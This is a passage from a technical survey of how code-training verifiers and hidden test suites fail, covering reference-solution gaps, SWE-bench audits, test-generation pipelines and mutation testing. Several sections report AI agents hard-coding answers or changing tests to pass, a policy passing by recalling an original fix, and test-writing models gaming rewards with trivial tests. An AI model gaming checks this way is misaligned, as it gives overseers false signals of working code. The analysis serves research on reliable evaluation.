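### Tested, required and reference behaviour

So far, every expected answer followed from the task description. In practice, a verifier often takes its answers from a reference solution, which does things that the description never asked for. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, a system that writes new tests for submissions that have already passed, describe a well-formed task as three nested sets of behaviour:

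$$\text{tested} \subseteq \text{required} \subseteq \text{reference}$$

The tests check some of what the task requires. The reference solution meets all the requirements and also reflects some choices that the task leaves open.

The second-largest-value task requires programs to handle negative numbers, but the five tests don't check this. False positives come from this gap between what the tests check and what the task requires. Suppose the description also doesn't mention lists like `[7, 7]`, which have no second-largest distinct value, and the reference solution returns `None` for them. Another programmer might reasonably raise an error instead. If somebody turns the reference's output for `[7, 7]` into a test, the suite will accept fewer programs, but only because it rejects that programmer's correct solution.

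A test writer who looks only at the reference can make this mistake repeatedly, because the reference's output doesn't show which parts the task required. Yao and colleagues give exact error messages as an example of such an incidental choice. A writer who works from the description alone avoids this problem but may get the expected answer wrong.

A task description can also leave some requirements unclear. In one task from DeepSWE, a set of repository tasks, the program had to accept destinations such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The description didn't specify whether the program also had to handle file names that contain a colon. The reference solution handles them, but many submissions don't.

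A difference from the reference patch is therefore only a reason to look more closely. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 169 patches that had passed their tests but behaved differently from the reference patch on a case described in the issue. A language model classified 60 of them as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. A second model classified 32 more as wrong, so the split is approximate, and no person reviewed the cases. In 15 of the harmless cases, the submitted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did. Because the reference patch lacks something the task requires in these cases, it would fail a test for the missing behaviour, and a team that keeps only tests the reference passes would discard that test.

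### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI looked for this kind of error in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks three experts each had already reviewed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

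| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

A task from the code checker Pylint shows how tests can require an implementation detail. The issue is a request for diagrams that use Python's type hints. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers happened to add in their fix and that isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch without a function of that name fails at the import, before any test checks a diagram.

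In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' change fixed three problems with one function, but the task description covers only one of them. The tests check all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are a common reason for such failures. If none of the other 362 tasks were flawed, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The true rate is probably higher, but the audit can't show by how much.

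OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 to be broken, which led to an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This estimate covers the whole public set, but it also includes tasks whose tests are too weak. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, that was the label the engineers chose most often.

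Overly strict tests are harder to pass when they are hidden. A policy with access to the Pylint tests would copy the name `get_annotation` from them. Without access, all eight rollouts may fix the bug but fail the tests, and the group then gives no training signal. If one rollout happens to use that name, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven other correct patches get −0.38 each.

A policy can also pass by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Such a test rewards knowledge of the project's history over the ability to fix the bug.

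When agents can read the tests, overly strict tests can encourage them to hard-code answers. Nine of the problems that Gabor and colleagues used had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid outputs. Three coding agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 4 of 435 attempts at the others. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, but on some of them hard-coding or changing the tests was practically the only way to pass. A checker that accepts every valid output would remove that incentive. For a task like the Pylint one, putting the required function name in the description would be enough.

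## Generating hidden tests

Contest websites such as Codeforces publish their problems, and many accepted solutions are public too, but most sites keep their tests secret. A team that wants to train a policy on these problems therefore usually has to generate its own hidden tests, which is hard to do well. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests, a widely used training set, compute the right answers but are too slow for the official tests.

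A pipeline for generating tests proposes inputs, discards invalid ones, obtains expected outputs, compares a submission's output with them, removes redundant tests, and measures the finished suite on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. A mistake in any step before the last can make the verifier accept wrong programs or reject correct ones.

### Proposing inputs

Suppose the description of the second-largest-value task now limits the input to a list of 2 to 200,000 integers between −10⁹ and 10⁹, with at least two distinct values.

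*Small exhaustive inputs* cover every valid case up to a tiny size. There are 324 valid lists of two to four numbers chosen from −1, 0, 1 and 2. Together they reject `keeps_duplicates`, `lookup`, `lower_median` and the program that starts its running maxima at 0. If the lists used only −1, 0 and 1, `lower_median` would pass them all, because it fails only on lists with at least four distinct values.

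*Random inputs* are easy to produce at any size, but large ones would almost never reject `keeps_duplicates`. Among lists of 200,000 random numbers from the full range, only about one in 20,000 has a repeated maximum.

*Extreme inputs* use the limits in the description. Programmers often start a running maximum at a number they expect to be lower than any input, such as −10⁶. A program that does this passes all 324 small lists but fails when every number is close to −10⁹.

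*Inputs aimed at slow solutions* make an inefficient program exceed the time limit. Sometimes a large input is enough, since a program that compares every number with every other needs 40 billion comparisons for the longest list. Other slow programs exceed the limit only on inputs with a special structure. An example from He and colleagues is a program that adds up the distances from every node of a tree to its root by walking each path separately. This takes little time in a random tree, where the length of a typical path grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, but in a chain of 100,000 nodes the average path has about 50,000 steps.

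Some programs compare long texts by comparing their hashes. They fail if two different texts have the same hash, but ordinary random tests are unlikely to include such a pair. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) construct these pairs deliberately in *CodeHacker*. For a 32-bit hash, about 75,000 random texts give an even chance that two have the same hash. The attack was appropriate for only about 0.4% of submissions, but it broke all of those.

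A language model can write small inputs directly, but for large ones, such as a graph with a million nodes, it has to write a generator program. He et al. use both methods. For some of the generators, they ask the model to describe several flawed solutions, find cases where these would fail, and write code that produces such cases. For problems with "Yes" or "No" answers, they ask for a separate generator for each answer, because otherwise nearly every random input might have the answer "No", and a program that always prints "No" would pass.

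The generator programs make the suite much better at rejecting wrong programs. When the suite contained only inputs that the model had written directly, 42% of the accepted programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, were correct. With all the input types, 79% were correct, and the suite still accepted about 92% of the correct programs. On the hardest problems, the share rose from 8% to 56%. Even with the full suite, then, 44% of the rewards on those problems would go to wrong programs, partly because such a small model seldom solves them. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, 18% would go to wrong programs.

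*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses exhaustive inputs, random and extreme inputs, and inputs aimed at slow solutions. Removing any one of these types raised the false-positive rate from 1.3% to between 1.4% and 1.7%, so the remaining types caught most of the same errors.

### Discarding invalid inputs

Contest problems restrict their inputs. If a problem allows only graphs without cycles, a correct program may crash or loop forever on a graph that has a cycle. A *validator* is a program that checks whether an input meets these restrictions.

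The tests in CodeContests came largely from random changes to existing inputs, which often break the problems' input constraints. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran validators on 1.18 million of these generated tests and found that only 67.1% were valid. Of the 10,166 problems measured for accuracy, more than 4,000 had test suites that accepted at most a tenth of the correct submissions. The two main causes were invalid inputs and missing rules for judging problems with several right answers. A policy would have learned almost nothing from these problems, even if its solutions were correct.

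Language models also write the validators, which can be too strict or too lenient. In one problem from Shi and colleagues, exponents could range from 0 to 29, but the validator rejected 0, so no test could check the smallest case. In another, the description allowed at most 100,000 friendships among up to 2,000 people, but the validator accepted a friendship between every pair, almost 2 million in total. A correct program fast enough for 100,000 friendships could then time out.

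Wang and colleagues run each validator on the sample inputs from the problem description. These are all valid, so the test catches validators that reject valid inputs but not ones that miss a constraint. Zhou and colleagues address this by having a model write 10 valid inputs and 30 slightly invalid ones. The model then writes three validators, and the pipeline keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. CodeHacker has a model repeatedly look for valid inputs the validator rejects and invalid ones it accepts, and repairs the validator each time the model finds one. But a model that misunderstands a constraint may make the same mistake in the validator and in labeling the inputs used to check it. Shi and colleagues needed human experts to fix the validator or the output checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

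### Obtaining expected outputs

Each test input needs an expected output, which an oracle supplies. CodeContests+, AutoCode and CodeHacker use a reference solution as the oracle. He et al. collect up to eight human-written solutions per problem and look for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs. They use the outputs on which those two agree as the expected outputs.

They applied this to 32,500 problems that had at least one human solution and used plain text input and output. The pipeline produced suites for 26,600 of them, or 81.9%, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem. The main reasons for failure were:

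| Reason | Share of the 32,500 problems |
|---|---|
| Every supposedly correct solution was wrong | 6.62% |
| The agreement rule removed all the outputs | 5.85% |
| The pipeline produced no valid inputs | 3.72% |

Bad or conflicting oracles therefore cost about three times as many problems as bad inputs did. The 26,600 suites form the HardTests dataset.

Agreement between solutions is useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three solutions gives the wrong output for an input 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If all three always make the same error together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more solutions that share the error doesn't help.

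Solutions are likely to share errors when they have passed the same weak tests. He and colleagues take some of their solutions from TACO. These count as verified because they pass TACO's tests, which are known to accept some wrong programs. If those tests include no large numbers, several verified solutions could fail on large numbers in the same way. He and colleagues reduce this risk by preferring solutions that a contest site has accepted.

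When Zhou and colleagues generate entirely new problems, no human solution exists. A model writes an efficient solution and a slow, simple one, and the pipeline keeps the problem only if the two agree on every test the slow one can finish. This check removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct efficient solution from 86% to 94%. The slow solution is unlikely to contain the same algorithmic mistake as the efficient one, but the same model wrote both, so both can be based on the same misreading of the problem.

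Another approach is to have a model write complete tests, expected outputs included, and choose the program that passes the most test suites. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, derive a condition for this vote to be reliable. Let p be the probability that a test's expected output is right, and c the average *branch coverage*, the share of the possible paths at decision points that the tests run. To choose a correct program with probability q′ from N candidates, each correct with probability q, using M independent suites, the tests need

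$$p \ge \frac{1+\sqrt{\frac{2}{M}\ln\left(\frac{1-q}{1-q'}N\right)}}{1+c}$$

With eight candidate programs that are each 40% likely to be correct, full branch coverage and a target of 95%, the bound requires the expected outputs to be right at least 65% of the time for 100 test suites and 55% for 1,000. Many mediocre tests can therefore replace a few good ones if the suites are independent. But one model usually writes all the suites, and if it misreads the task, they are no longer independent and even 1,000 suites can favor the same wrong program.

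### Comparing outputs

For most contest problems, the grading program can compare the submission's output with the expected text. But about a quarter of the problems in HardTests have several right answers, sometimes too many to store, such as all the valid orderings of a graph. These problems need a *checker*, a program that reads the input and decides whether the submitted answer is valid. Checkers also accept decimal numbers that differ only by rounding, and "yes" in place of "YES".

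Wang and colleagues report that model-written checkers err most often by rejecting correct answers. They test each checker on the sample answer from the problem description, which may be only one of many valid answers. AutoCode again chooses the best of three candidate checkers, using 40 outputs that include plausible wrong answers.

Checkers can be too lenient as well. One problem in Shi and colleagues' case studies requires a phone number split by hyphens into groups of two or three digits. The original checker deleted all spaces before checking the answer, so it accepted answers containing spaces, which the problem forbids. On problems with several right answers, their repaired checkers raised the acceptance rate of correct programs from 95.5% to 96.6% and the rejection rate of wrong ones from 82.1% to 84.0%.

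### Removing redundant tests

Every test takes processor time on every rollout, so a large suite should not spend that time repeating itself. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, estimate how much a set of k tests is worth if the average correlation between their verdicts is ρ:

$$k_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If 16 tests have an average correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 1.9 independent tests. Nunez and Najafirad remove invalid tests first, then tests with the same input as another, and finally tests that pass and fail exactly the same programs as another.

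This last step can discard a test that would matter later. Among the four programs in the second-largest example, `[4, 9, 9]` and `[8, 3, 8]` both reject `keeps_duplicates` and `lookup` and accept the other two, so one of these tests looks redundant. But a new program that removes repeated values only when they are next to each other would pass `[4, 9, 9]` and fail `[8, 3, 8]`. A team that removes redundant tests before training judges redundancy by programs that the policy may no longer write by the end of training. AutoCode instead removes duplicate inputs and then keeps a mix of sizes, structures and difficulties.

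### How the four pipelines compare

| | Inputs | Expected outputs | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests | Written by a model directly and through generators, some aimed at flawed solutions | Two of up to eight human solutions must agree | One, written by a model |
| CodeContests+ | One generator program, run with about 20 different settings | Reference solution | One, tried on the sample inputs; its error messages help the model repair the generator |
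| AutoCode | Exhaustive, random and extreme, and aimed at slow solutions | Reference solution | Best of three on 40 labelled inputs |
| CodeHacker | Aimed at particular wrong submissions, added to CodeContests+ | Reference solution | Attacked and repaired repeatedly |

Two of the papers measured several datasets on submissions with known verdicts. Zhou and colleagues used 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, to 7,538 problems. Shi and colleagues used 2,000 problems, and the table shows their results for the 1,000 that need no special checker. "Correct accepted" is the true-positive rate, and "wrong rejected" is the true-negative rate.

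| | Correct accepted (Zhou) | Wrong rejected (Zhou) | Correct accepted (Shi) | Wrong rejected (Shi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 76.3% |
| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% | 96.5% | 83.7% |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% | – | – |
| CodeHacker | – | – | 95.9% | 96.3% |

The two halves of the table differ so much because Shi and colleagues removed every invalid input before measuring. The original CodeContests suite looks strict in the left half because its invalid inputs make it reject correct and wrong programs alike. Without those inputs, it accepts nearly all correct programs and is the worst at rejecting wrong ones. AutoCode's and CodeHacker's figures therefore can't be compared with each other.

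On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, AutoCode has J = 0.82 and HardTests has 0.62. But each team's method scores highest in its own comparison, and CodeHacker has a further advantage because it generates tests to break wrong submissions that CodeContests+ accepts and is evaluated on problems from the same dataset. Its rejection rate could be well below 96.3% for wrong programs that weren't used to generate its tests.

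AutoCode's verdicts matched the official ones 98.7% of the time on another 720 recent Codeforces problems, compared with 91.1% on the large benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer evaluation used a stronger model to write the tests, and language models rather than people wrote the submissions.

Three of the four teams used their tests to train models. HardTests (He et al.) trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with its own, then tested it on 105 new problems. With one try per problem, the model solved 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with HardTests' tests. With ten tries, the figures were 56.2%, 57.1% and 64.8%. CodeContests+ (Wang et al.) trained a 32-billion-parameter model. Replacing the original CodeContests tests with the CodeContests+ tests raised the model's success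 rate from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which solved 126 of 287 new problems after training on CodeContests+ and 134 after training on the version with CodeHacker's extra tests. All three results favour the better tests, but each comparison appears to rest on one training run per suite, and a difference of eight problems could easily be due to chance.

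### Stronger tests for repository tasks

Repository tasks start with tests that developers wrote to check their own fix, and those developers had no reason to anticipate the mistakes in other patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) generates additional tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages.

In the first stage, a model reads the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, and writes new tests. It then looks for tests that depend on details of the gold patch, such as an exact error message, and makes them more general. Next, *program slicing* finds the lines that can affect the changed code or be affected by it. If a patch changed how a program computes a limit, the slice would include the line that reads the limit from a settings file and the branch that handles a missing limit. Yu and colleagues limit the slice to the same function or class to keep the analysis manageable. A coverage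 tool shows which of these lines no test has run, and the model writes tests for them.

Running a line doesn't show that its result is right, so the second stage looks for wrong patches that still pass. A model makes subtle changes to the gold patch, and three models vote on whether each altered patch is relevant to the issue and whether it still behaves correctly. The model then writes a test to reject each wrong patch that passed, and loosens any test that rejects a correct one.

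Yu and colleagues then regraded 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and 251 of the 500 tasks had at least one previously accepted patch that failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. An earlier method, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

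The model's first batch of additional tests rejected previously accepted patches on 190 tasks, which is most of the final total. Slicing and coverage raised the count to 198, and the altered patches raised it to 251.

It can be hard to tell a wrong patch from an unfair test, as one group of rejected patches shows. One Django issue was a request for a new way to pass a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 patches that had been accepted do not, so they fail if the password is a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. Their summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so whether the conversion is a requirement or a detail of the gold patch is a matter of judgement.

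### What the reference gate misses

These pipelines rely on a *reference gate*, a rule that discards any test the reference solution fails. The gate removes tests that crash and tests whose expected output a model guessed wrongly. If the reference solution supplies the expected outputs, every reliable test passes automatically.

The gate guarantees only that the suite accepts the reference solution. The suite may still reject other correct solutions. For example, the original task left the output for `[7, 7]` open, so a test that requires the reference's output passes the gate but rejects correct programs that handle the case differently. The gate also discards good tests if the reference misses a requirement, as it does in some of the tasks Rajan examined.

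SWE-ABS shows that this problem occurs in practice. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 (10.6%) still had tests that required details of the gold patch, even though these tests had passed the gate and the step meant to make them more general. They corrected the tests before computing the 19.8%. If we leave out those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 of the 11,041 patches (15.2%).

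The 10.6%, reported as a false-negative rate, is the share of tasks with an unfair test. The share of correct patches that the tests reject could be higher or lower. A training team that generates thousands of suites without inspecting them should expect many unfair tests to remain.

A better check is to run each new test on several correct solutions written by different people. Contest problems often have dozens, but a repository task usually has one gold patch. The correct variants that SWE-ABS generates are a partial substitute. Because they are edited copies of the gold patch, they will often keep its error messages and function names, so they would all pass a test that requires those details.

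### Tests that follow the policy's mistakes

A fixed test suite catches the mistakes its makers anticipated, but the policy's mistakes change as it learns. CodeHacker suggests a way to keep up, because it starts from a particular wrong program. A model reads a wrong submission that the current tests accept, runs small experiments on it to confirm a suspected bug, and writes code to generate an input that triggers the bug. An attack counts only if the input is valid, the reference solution handles it and the submission fails. In Shi and colleagues' evaluation, DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the submissions with its reasoning mode on and 23.8% with it off.

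A team could attack its policy's accepted programs during training and add every input that breaks one to the suite. But CodeHacker's targets came with official verdicts, so each was known to contain a bug, whereas new programs from the policy have no verdict. He et al. obtained verdicts for generated programs by submitting them to Codeforces, but they note that this is far too slow for training. Without verdicts, the team would have to attack correct programs too, and a failed attack wouldn't prove that a program is correct.

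Adding tests also changes the reward, so the average reward can fall after an update to the suite even if the policy is no worse. The team needs a fixed set of held-out tests to tell whether the policy itself has become worse.

### Training a model to write tests

Reinforcement learning can also train the model that writes tests. A natural reward for a test is the share of candidate programs that pass it, since a test that rejects everything is probably wrong. The easiest way to earn this reward is to write a test that every program passes, such as one that checks that `[1, 2]` gives 1. Nunez and Najafirad call this *permissiveness collapse*.

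The test writer in CVeDRL, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, earns its reward from a given correct solution. A test that crashes gets −2, one that the solution fails gets −1.5, and one that passes gets its branch coverage, between 0 and 1. This builds the reference gate into the reward. With a plain coverage reward, the model mostly wrote tests for ordinary inputs and neglected boundary cases. The researchers therefore replaced the coverage c with

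$$\frac{e^{\alpha c}-1}{e^{\alpha}-1}$$

which makes the last few branches worth more. If α is 3, going from 90% to 100% coverage adds 0.27 to the reward instead of 0.10. However, a test that runs every branch and checks nothing would still earn the full coverage reward.

Nunez and Najafirad reward tests for separating better programs from worse ones. Their system, CoVer, trains one model to write both programs and tests. At each step, the model writes 16 programs and 32 tests for a task, and the system keeps 16 of the tests. Each program's score, y, is the share of the dataset's existing tests that it passes. If E is the list of a generated test's verdicts on the programs, the test earns

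$$r = \begin{cases} I(E;y) & \text{if } \operatorname{Cov}(E,y) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the test's verdict on a program reduces our uncertainty about the program's score. The covariance condition requires that better programs tend to pass.

Suppose that three of eight programs are correct and score 1, while the other five score 0.4. The two rewards rank four possible tests very differently:

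| Programs that pass the test | Pass-rate reward | Information-gain reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1.00 | 0 |
| The three correct ones and two wrong ones | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Only the five wrong ones | 0.63 | 0 |
| Only the three correct ones | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The pass-rate reward ranks the useless test highest and the perfect test lowest. The score y is a fraction because, early in training, there may be no program that passes all the existing tests. An all-or-nothing score would then be 0 for every program, and no test could receive a reward.

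The estimate of mutual information is unreliable with only 16 programs. If they all have different scores, each score identifies one program and therefore determines its verdict. Any test that half the programs pass then gets the maximum of 1 bit, as long as the covariance is positive.

CoVer raised the average success rate on five benchmarks from 30.2% to 35.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8% to 42.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Some of that gain presumably comes from ordinary training on the existing tests, which still determine the reward for programs. The improvement over ReasonFlux-Coder, another model trained to write both programs and tests, was 1.4 points at the smaller size and 0.8 at the larger.

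CoVer's new tests change with the policy because the model writes them at each step, but the reward can't be used to train the model to find bugs that the existing suite misses. `keeps_duplicates` and the correct program both pass all three of the original second-largest tests, so both have y = 1. If every other program in the group also has y = 1, a new test with the list `[4, 9, 9]` gets no reward for distinguishing `keeps_duplicates` from the correct program.

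## Mutation scores: measuring which faults the tests catch

CoVer's reward can't help a model find bugs that the existing tests miss. *Mutation testing*, a technique from the 1970s, avoids this limitation by producing its own wrong programs. It makes one small change to a copy of a correct program and checks whether the tests reject the copy. The altered copy is a *mutant*, and a test that rejects it *kills* it.

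Scoring a test suite takes five steps:

1. Confirm that the original program is correct and passes the suite.
2. Apply a list of small changes, such as replacing `+` with `-` or `<` with `<=`, one to each copy.
3. Discard copies that don't compile, duplicates, and mutants that still behave correctly.
4. Run the suite on each remaining mutant.
5. Divide the number of mutants killed by the number that remained. The result is the *mutation score*.

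The correct program for the second-largest-value task, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, is short enough to do this by hand. Here are four mutants and their outputs, with the wrong ones in bold:

| Mutant | `[1, 2, 3]` (expected 2) | `[5, 9]` (expected 5) | `[10, 4, 7]` (expected 7) | `[4, 9, 9]` (expected 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 2 | 5 | 7 | **9** |
| `sorted(set(xs))[-1]` | **3** | **9** | **10** | **9** |
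| `sorted(set(xs))[-3]` | **1** | **error** | **4** | **error** |
| `sorted(set(xs))[1]` | 2 | **9** | 7 | **9** |

The three original tests kill three of the four mutants, for a score of 75%. The surviving mutant, `keeps_duplicates`, shows what kind of test is missing. Adding a test with the input `[4, 9, 9]` kills it and raises the score to 100%.

A perfect mutation score means only that the tests reject the faults someone chose to introduce. The lower-median program still passes all four tests, but the score doesn't reflect this because none of the four changes produces that program's mistake.

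*Code coverage*, a more common measure, is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, whether or not they check the results. A single test that calls this function on `[1, 2, 3]` and requires only that it return something gives 100% coverage but kills none of the four mutants. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who generated 31,000 test suites for five software systems. Among suites of similar size, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with mutation score, which the study used to measure effectiveness. The study therefore doesn't show which of the two better predicts whether a suite will find real bugs.

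### Equivalent mutants and kill witnesses

Some changes don't make a program wrong. Suppose a loop finds the largest number in a list by replacing its current best whenever `x > best`. If `>` becomes `>=`, the loop sometimes replaces a number with an equal one, but the result is the same. The changed program is an *equivalent mutant*, and no sound test can kill it. Equivalence also depends on which inputs are valid. If the numbers in the second-largest-value task were always different, dropping `set` would be harmless.

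Equivalent mutants left in the count make every suite's score too low. No algorithm can find them all, but a team can require every mutant to have a *kill witness*, a valid input on which the mutant fails. For example, `[4, 9, 9]` is a kill witness for the mutant without `set`.

This rule keeps equivalent mutants out of the count, but it also excludes real faults for which nobody has found a failing input. Those are probably the hardest faults to detect, so the score may be too high.

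### What KernelBench's official check misses

*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used kill witnesses to test KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast GPU kernels (programs that perform an operation on a graphics processor). KernelBench's official check runs the submission and a reference program on five random inputs, and accepts the submission if the outputs are close enough. Researchers have also used this check as a training reward.

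The team took correct kernels for 188 problems and applied about 120 rules for changing them, which produced 10,303 mutants. Of these, 1,594 didn't compile, 456 were duplicates or equivalent to the original, and 869 had no kill witness, meaning no known input that distinguished them from the original. The score is computed from the remaining 7,384 mutants, which are part of the public collection KernelBench-M.

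The official check missed 1,248 of them, or 16.9%. If all 869 mutants without a witness were real faults too, the figure would be 25.7%. The rate varies greatly with the type of fault:

| Type of fault | Mutants | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | `+` becomes `-` |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | Rows and columns swapped |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | Ties broken differently |
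| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | Last elements skipped |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% | Threads no longer wait for each other |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | Sums stored with too few digits |

Arithmetic faults make up almost half of the mutants, and precision faults less than 4%. If every type counted equally, the official check would miss about 28% instead of 16.9%. The overall score therefore depends on how many mutants of each type the rules produce.

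Many of the missed faults are persistent errors. KernelBench draws many of its inputs from between 0 and 1, so a kernel that fails to replace negative numbers with 0 still gives the right output on them. The input sizes also divide evenly among the processor's thread blocks, so the code that handles leftover elements never runs, and the tests miss any faults in it. More random inputs with the same range and sizes would not reveal either kind of fault.

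### Tolerances that are too loose and inputs that are too harsh

Precision faults escape mainly because of the tolerance. Because of rounding, two correct kernels rarely produce exactly the same output, so KernelBench accepts each output value if

$$|\text{output}-\text{expected}| \le 0.01 + 0.01\,|\text{expected}|$$

For large values, this allows an error of about 1%. For very small values, the fixed 0.01 can be larger than the value. In one problem, the kernel must compute the softmax of 393,216 numbers, which converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. The average share is about 0.0000025 and the tolerance is about 4,000 times that, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

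Testing with larger and more varied numbers helps only up to a point. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 positive and negative numbers. They largely cancel, so the expected sum can be close to zero and the tolerance close to 0.01. The rounding errors don't shrink with the sum, because they depend on the size of the numbers being added. When Du and colleagues multiplied such inputs by 300, a correct kernel failed. Large inputs that all have the same sign are safer, because the sum and the tolerance grow with them.

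The team also rebuilt a published fuzzing method from its description, with input sizes that vary by a factor of a million. The rebuilt version detected 86.2% of a slightly larger set of mutants, but rejected correct kernels 107 times. The original code isn't public and might behave differently. A mutation score alone would not have revealed the false rejections, because inputs that make correct kernels fail can also make mutants fail. Each kill witness therefore had to be an input on which the correct kernel passes.

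On a few problems, even the reference program would fail a fair check. One reference differs by up to 0.74 from the same calculation at higher precision, far outside the tolerance. We therefore can't reliably judge any kernel that works at the reference's precision on that problem.

Mutants can also show why a repaired check is better. KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version of the benchmark, detects 8.5 percentage points more of the mutants than the official check. Its new inputs account for 4.0 points and its tighter tolerance for 4.5. Its four input types all multiply the original numbers by a constant and leave the input's dimensions unchanged, so they can't reach the code for leftover elements.

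Choosing inputs well mattered more than having many. Du and colleagues recorded which inputs kill which mutants, then repeatedly picked the input that killed the most remaining mutants. Two inputs per problem chosen this way detected 98.0% of the mutants, while the five official inputs detected 83.1%. To check that the selection wasn't fitted to particular mutants, they chose inputs using half the mutants and tested them on the other half, where two inputs detected 94.8%. The same rules generated both halves, so this check doesn't show whether the inputs would catch new types of fault.

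A language model can write such inputs too. In a test on 1,154 mutants that the official inputs had missed, a model prompted with a general warning about subtle bugs wrote inputs that killed 42.9%. When the prompt listed fault types and safe input sizes, the inputs killed 61.0%. When it showed ten actual mutants instead, they killed fewer, 57.3%, because the model tailored them to those ten. The model had more attempts per problem with the list, which may explain part of the list's lead.

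### Rewarding tests for killing mutants

Mutation scores can also serve as a reward for a model that writes tests. The simplest reward would be the score of the whole suite, but this doesn't penalize tests that kill only mutants other tests already kill.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, train a model to write tests one at a time and reward each test only for mutants that the previous tests missed. The reward for the test at position t is

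$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_{\text{fail}} & \text{if the test fails to run} \\ -\rho_t & \text{if it kills no new mutants} \\ \alpha q + \beta \Delta & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

Here R_fail is a large penalty, Δ is the weighted number of newly killed mutants, and q is a score for how specific the test's assertions are. The penalty ρ grows with the test's position in the suite, so redundant tests receive a larger penalty the later they appear. If earlier tests killed mutants 1 to 3 and the next one kills mutants 2 to 4, only mutant 4 counts toward its Δ.

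On HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, the trained model killed 74.0% of the mutants with an average of 6.1 tests. CodeRM-8B, the model it started from, killed 45.5% with an average of 7.6. One mutant checked whether rotating a list could sort it, but skipped rotations by exactly one place. The trained model caught this fault with a test on `[2, 1]`, which needs exactly that rotation, while CodeRM-8B's longer tests missed it.

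*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the whole test suite at once, which is faster but makes it harder to tell which tests contributed to the reward. A suite's basic reward is 0.8 times its mutation score plus 0.2 times the share of its tests that the reference solution passes, with no reward for coverage.

Two additions favour short suites with useful tests. The first is a bonus for any suite that no other suite in the group beats. One suite beats another if it has a higher reward with no more tests, or the same reward with fewer tests. The second adjusts the advantage separately for each test. Suppose three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, respectively. Their average contribution is 14%, so the first test is 26 points above average and the others are 12 and 14 points below. The adjustment adds half of each difference (+0.13, −0.06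 and −0.07) to the advantage of the tokens in that test.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, apply the idea to repository tasks. The policy writes a patch and a test for it. The training system then makes altered versions of the patch, using fixed rules and a second language model, and runs the task's existing tests on them. The versions that fail those tests, together with failed patches from other rollouts, form the set of wrong patches that the policy's test should reject. The reward is

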